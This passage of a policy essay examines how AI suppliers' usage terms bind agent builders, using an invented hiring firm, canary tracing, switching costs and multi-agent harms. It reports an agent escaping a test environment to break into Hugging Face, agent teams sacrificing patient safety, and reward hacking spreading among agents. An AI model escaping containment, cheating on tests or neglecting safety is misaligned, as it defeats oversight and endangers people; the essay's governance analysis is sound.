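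The supplier does not control or directly observe the agent's tools and permissions either, because these are on the builder's machines. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim, by contrast, sees what the agent did but not which supplier's model it used or whose account it ran on. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but it had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

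Both gaps make terms weaker, but suppliers could narrow them. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive signal, or canary, in something the agent will read. With Pellworth's agent, it might work like this:

1. An authorised body, such as an employment regulator, submits a job application containing an invented certificate number.
2. It notes when the agent processes the application.
3. It asks Anthropic to search its logs for that number within those few minutes.
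4. A match identifies Pellworth's account, and Anthropic can investigate.

In tests, the method worked almost perfectly when the builder was not trying to hide. A dishonest builder could rewrite each application before the model saw it. For such cases, the researchers put the signal in the meaning of the content, which the agent needs to do its job. The method works only if the supplier has kept the logs, and it would not show whether a recruiter had read the CV.

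A supplier sees more if it also runs the agent. Anthropic offers a hosting service that records each session, including every tool call and its result. If Pellworth used it and built its approval step as a tool, Anthropic's systems would hold a record of each approval. Approvals two seconds apart would be suspicious, though a recruiter could avoid suspicion by waiting before each click.

### Builders without licences

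A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose her licence and her career, but nobody needs a licence to build a hiring agent, and Pellworth's founders may never have worked in recruitment. This makes platform and supplier terms weaker for AI agents, because professional habits can keep people following a rule even when enforcement is light. The FDA, for example, ended the clozapine programme partly because it expected psychiatrists to keep testing patients' blood without it.

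The difference in professional norms between doctors and agent builders is smaller than it looks, since many licensed doctors prescribed fast-acting fentanyl to patients it could kill. Some end users also have professional norms. If a hospital or law firm uses an agent, the person who reviews its work may have a licence to lose even if the builder does not.

Programmers may already be developing norms for supervising agents. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without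 necessarily making agents safer.

The same habit might not work in hiring. Programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### How easily a builder can replace the model

According to McCoy and colleagues, a seller of counterfeit goods who changed banks could often forfeit a deposit of more than $1 million, whereas a barred API user may lose only a little prepaid credit. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them.

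Changing models can also take very little technical work. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot in October. The model's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so he only had to give his existing tool a new web address, key and model name. The model cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

Aggregators, which sell many companies' models through one API, make switching even easier. Developers who use OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, can name fallback models in advance (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). If one model became unavailable, a developer's requests could go to another without anyone rewriting the agent.

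#### How far open models lag behind

A builder barred by every major developer could still use an open model, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated these gaps by finding the first day that a public closed model had matched each open model's score on an index of benchmarks. The gaps may be wider, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

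How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what is measured. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported an average lag of four months for general capabilities in May 2026, and six to seven months for hacking in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Private benchmarks may be a better guide, because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

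Even a gap of ten months would hardly matter for some agents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, but says both can handle tasks of under eight hours. A recruiter needs only minutes to read a CV, so Pellworth could probably manage with an open model. It might even prefer one, because no supplier can change or shut down a model that the company runs itself. AISI acknowledges this advantage, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

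#### What keeps large builders where they are

Large builders often find it much harder to switch models. A bank would have to test its agent again, repeat its security checks and perhaps get approval from its own customers. Demirer and colleagues studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, which suggest that many firms are attached to one model. In any given month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the rest concentrated over 90% of their usage on one. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet their share of usage stayed below 30%.

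But a firm that uses a single model may do so because it prefers that model, and could still switch if it had to. The data also end in 2025, before the most recent open models came out.

### The threat of a cut-off for two builders

The threat of losing access can vary greatly between builders, as two invented examples show. One is a man with a single anonymous account who runs an agent that writes fake product reviews. The other is Corrane, a 300-employee firm that sells insurers a claims-handling agent built around one supplier's model. Corrane is considering letting the agent refuse claims without human review. All figures are illustrative.

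| | Anonymous reviewer | Corrane |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the violation (g) | $500 a month | $600,000 a year |
| Loss from one cut-off (L) | $50 in credit and time | $6 million in retesting and lost sales |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter (g ÷ L) | Over 100%, so impossible | 10% |
| What could change L | Identity checks raise it to $350 | A second model kept ready lowers it to $1 million |
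| Chance then needed | Still over 100% | 60% |

The supplier can deter the reviewer only by closing his accounts faster than he can profit from them. If each account costs him $50, the supplier would have to close more than ten a month. If identity checks raised that cost to $350, closing two a month would be enough.

Corrane has far more to lose, but the supplier is unlikely to notice missing human review. If the chance of punishment is 3%, Corrane's expected loss is $180,000, so it still gains by breaking the rule. If the violation were visible in the text and the chance of punishment were 30%, the expected loss would be $1.8 million, and Corrane would have good reason to comply.

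A second model would cut that expected loss to $300,000 and make breaking the rule profitable again, even if Corrane kept the second model only as a precaution against events like the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

The supplier might also hesitate to cut Corrane off if Corrane paid it several million dollars a year. But Corrane might comply anyway, because lawsuits over wrongly refused claims could cost it more than losing the model.

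### A model that changes after testing

A doctor can generally expect a drug to have the same active ingredient next year. But an AI developer can retire a model, release a new version or change its filters, and the builder remains responsible for what the agent does afterwards. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models in late 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

Suppose Pellworth tests its agent on 1,000 old applications and finds that the model wrongly marks down 20 people. A new version wrongly marks down only ten, but eight of them have career gaps, and the old version treated applicants with gaps fairly. Pellworth would discover the new problem only if it repeated the test and checked who the ten were. A rule that makes builders responsible for their agents is weaker if the builders don't know when to test again.

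A builder who buys through an intermediary may also get a different model from the one it ordered. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a method designed to detect this by repeatedly asking the model to choose between tools and comparing its choices with the genuine model's. The method is much less sensitive to hidden instructions that don't change which tools the model chooses.

Changes can also strengthen terms. When Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' report, the filter protected every user at once, without thousands of builders having to read a warning. Suppliers can reduce the disruption by announcing changes early and keeping old versions available for a while, though those versions will still have their weaknesses.

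### A supplier that sells its own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that compete with their customers' products, whereas Visa doesn't compete with the pharmacies that accept its cards. Companies that build coding agents on Claude, for example, buy their main component from a competitor, because Anthropic also sells Claude Code. Anthropic based one study of Claude Code on about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people, and says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

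Supplier terms are weaker when the supplier also sells agents that compete with its customers' products, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Competition encourages the secrecy that Van Loo warned about, which makes violations less likely to be detected. A builder may also suspect that a penalty is meant to remove a rival. And if Anthropic breaks its own rules, no outside supplier can withdraw Claude from Claude Code.

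The conflict also exists outside AI. Apple sells its own apps alongside those it reviews, yet it enforces some of its rules effectively. It can help to have an outside company do the monitoring, as AWS does for some Claude models, but AWS may also have competing products.

A supplier that sells its own agent also learns what it can reasonably ask of builders. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. Anthropic reports that the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

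### Harm from several agents together

Usage policies make each builder responsible for its own agent, but several agents can cause harm together even if each follows its instructions. Suppose job seekers start using agents that each send out 500 tailored applications a week. Pellworth's agent correctly passes every application to a recruiter, but soon so many arrive that the recruiters stop reading them. The supermarket chain has then broken the review rule, but no single supplier's contract covers all the agents that created the problem.

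*Worse Together* (2026) studied agents that served different users and competed for shared resources in simulations. Group outcomes were worse than when a single agent coordinated everyone's requests.

#### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can also fail together when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

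The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, keeping false stories out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Tests of one agent therefore don't let a supplier predict how safely a team will act, and neither do tests of the same team on another task.

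Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Controlling statistically for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about four points. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

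Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. The study tested only Claude models.

#### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they learn to cheat from one another. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

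When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Cheating spread less when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

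A supplier that punishes one builder may act too late if other agents have already seen the violation. But the experiments used only one kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. In the networks, no agent cheated on the next problem.

The supplier may do more good by improving the model than by adding a rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If that behaviour held in real use, everyone building on the model would benefit without having to read or obey a new rule. The improvement would not protect them from agents running on other companies' models.

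A supplier could also require anyone who runs a team of agents to put one in charge of safety. Pellworth could comply if it owned the whole team. But suppose the supermarket chain connected Pellworth's agent to a scheduling agent from a second builder and a payroll agent from a third, each using a different supplier's model. Only the chain could then put one agent in charge of the others, and it has no contract with any of the three suppliers.
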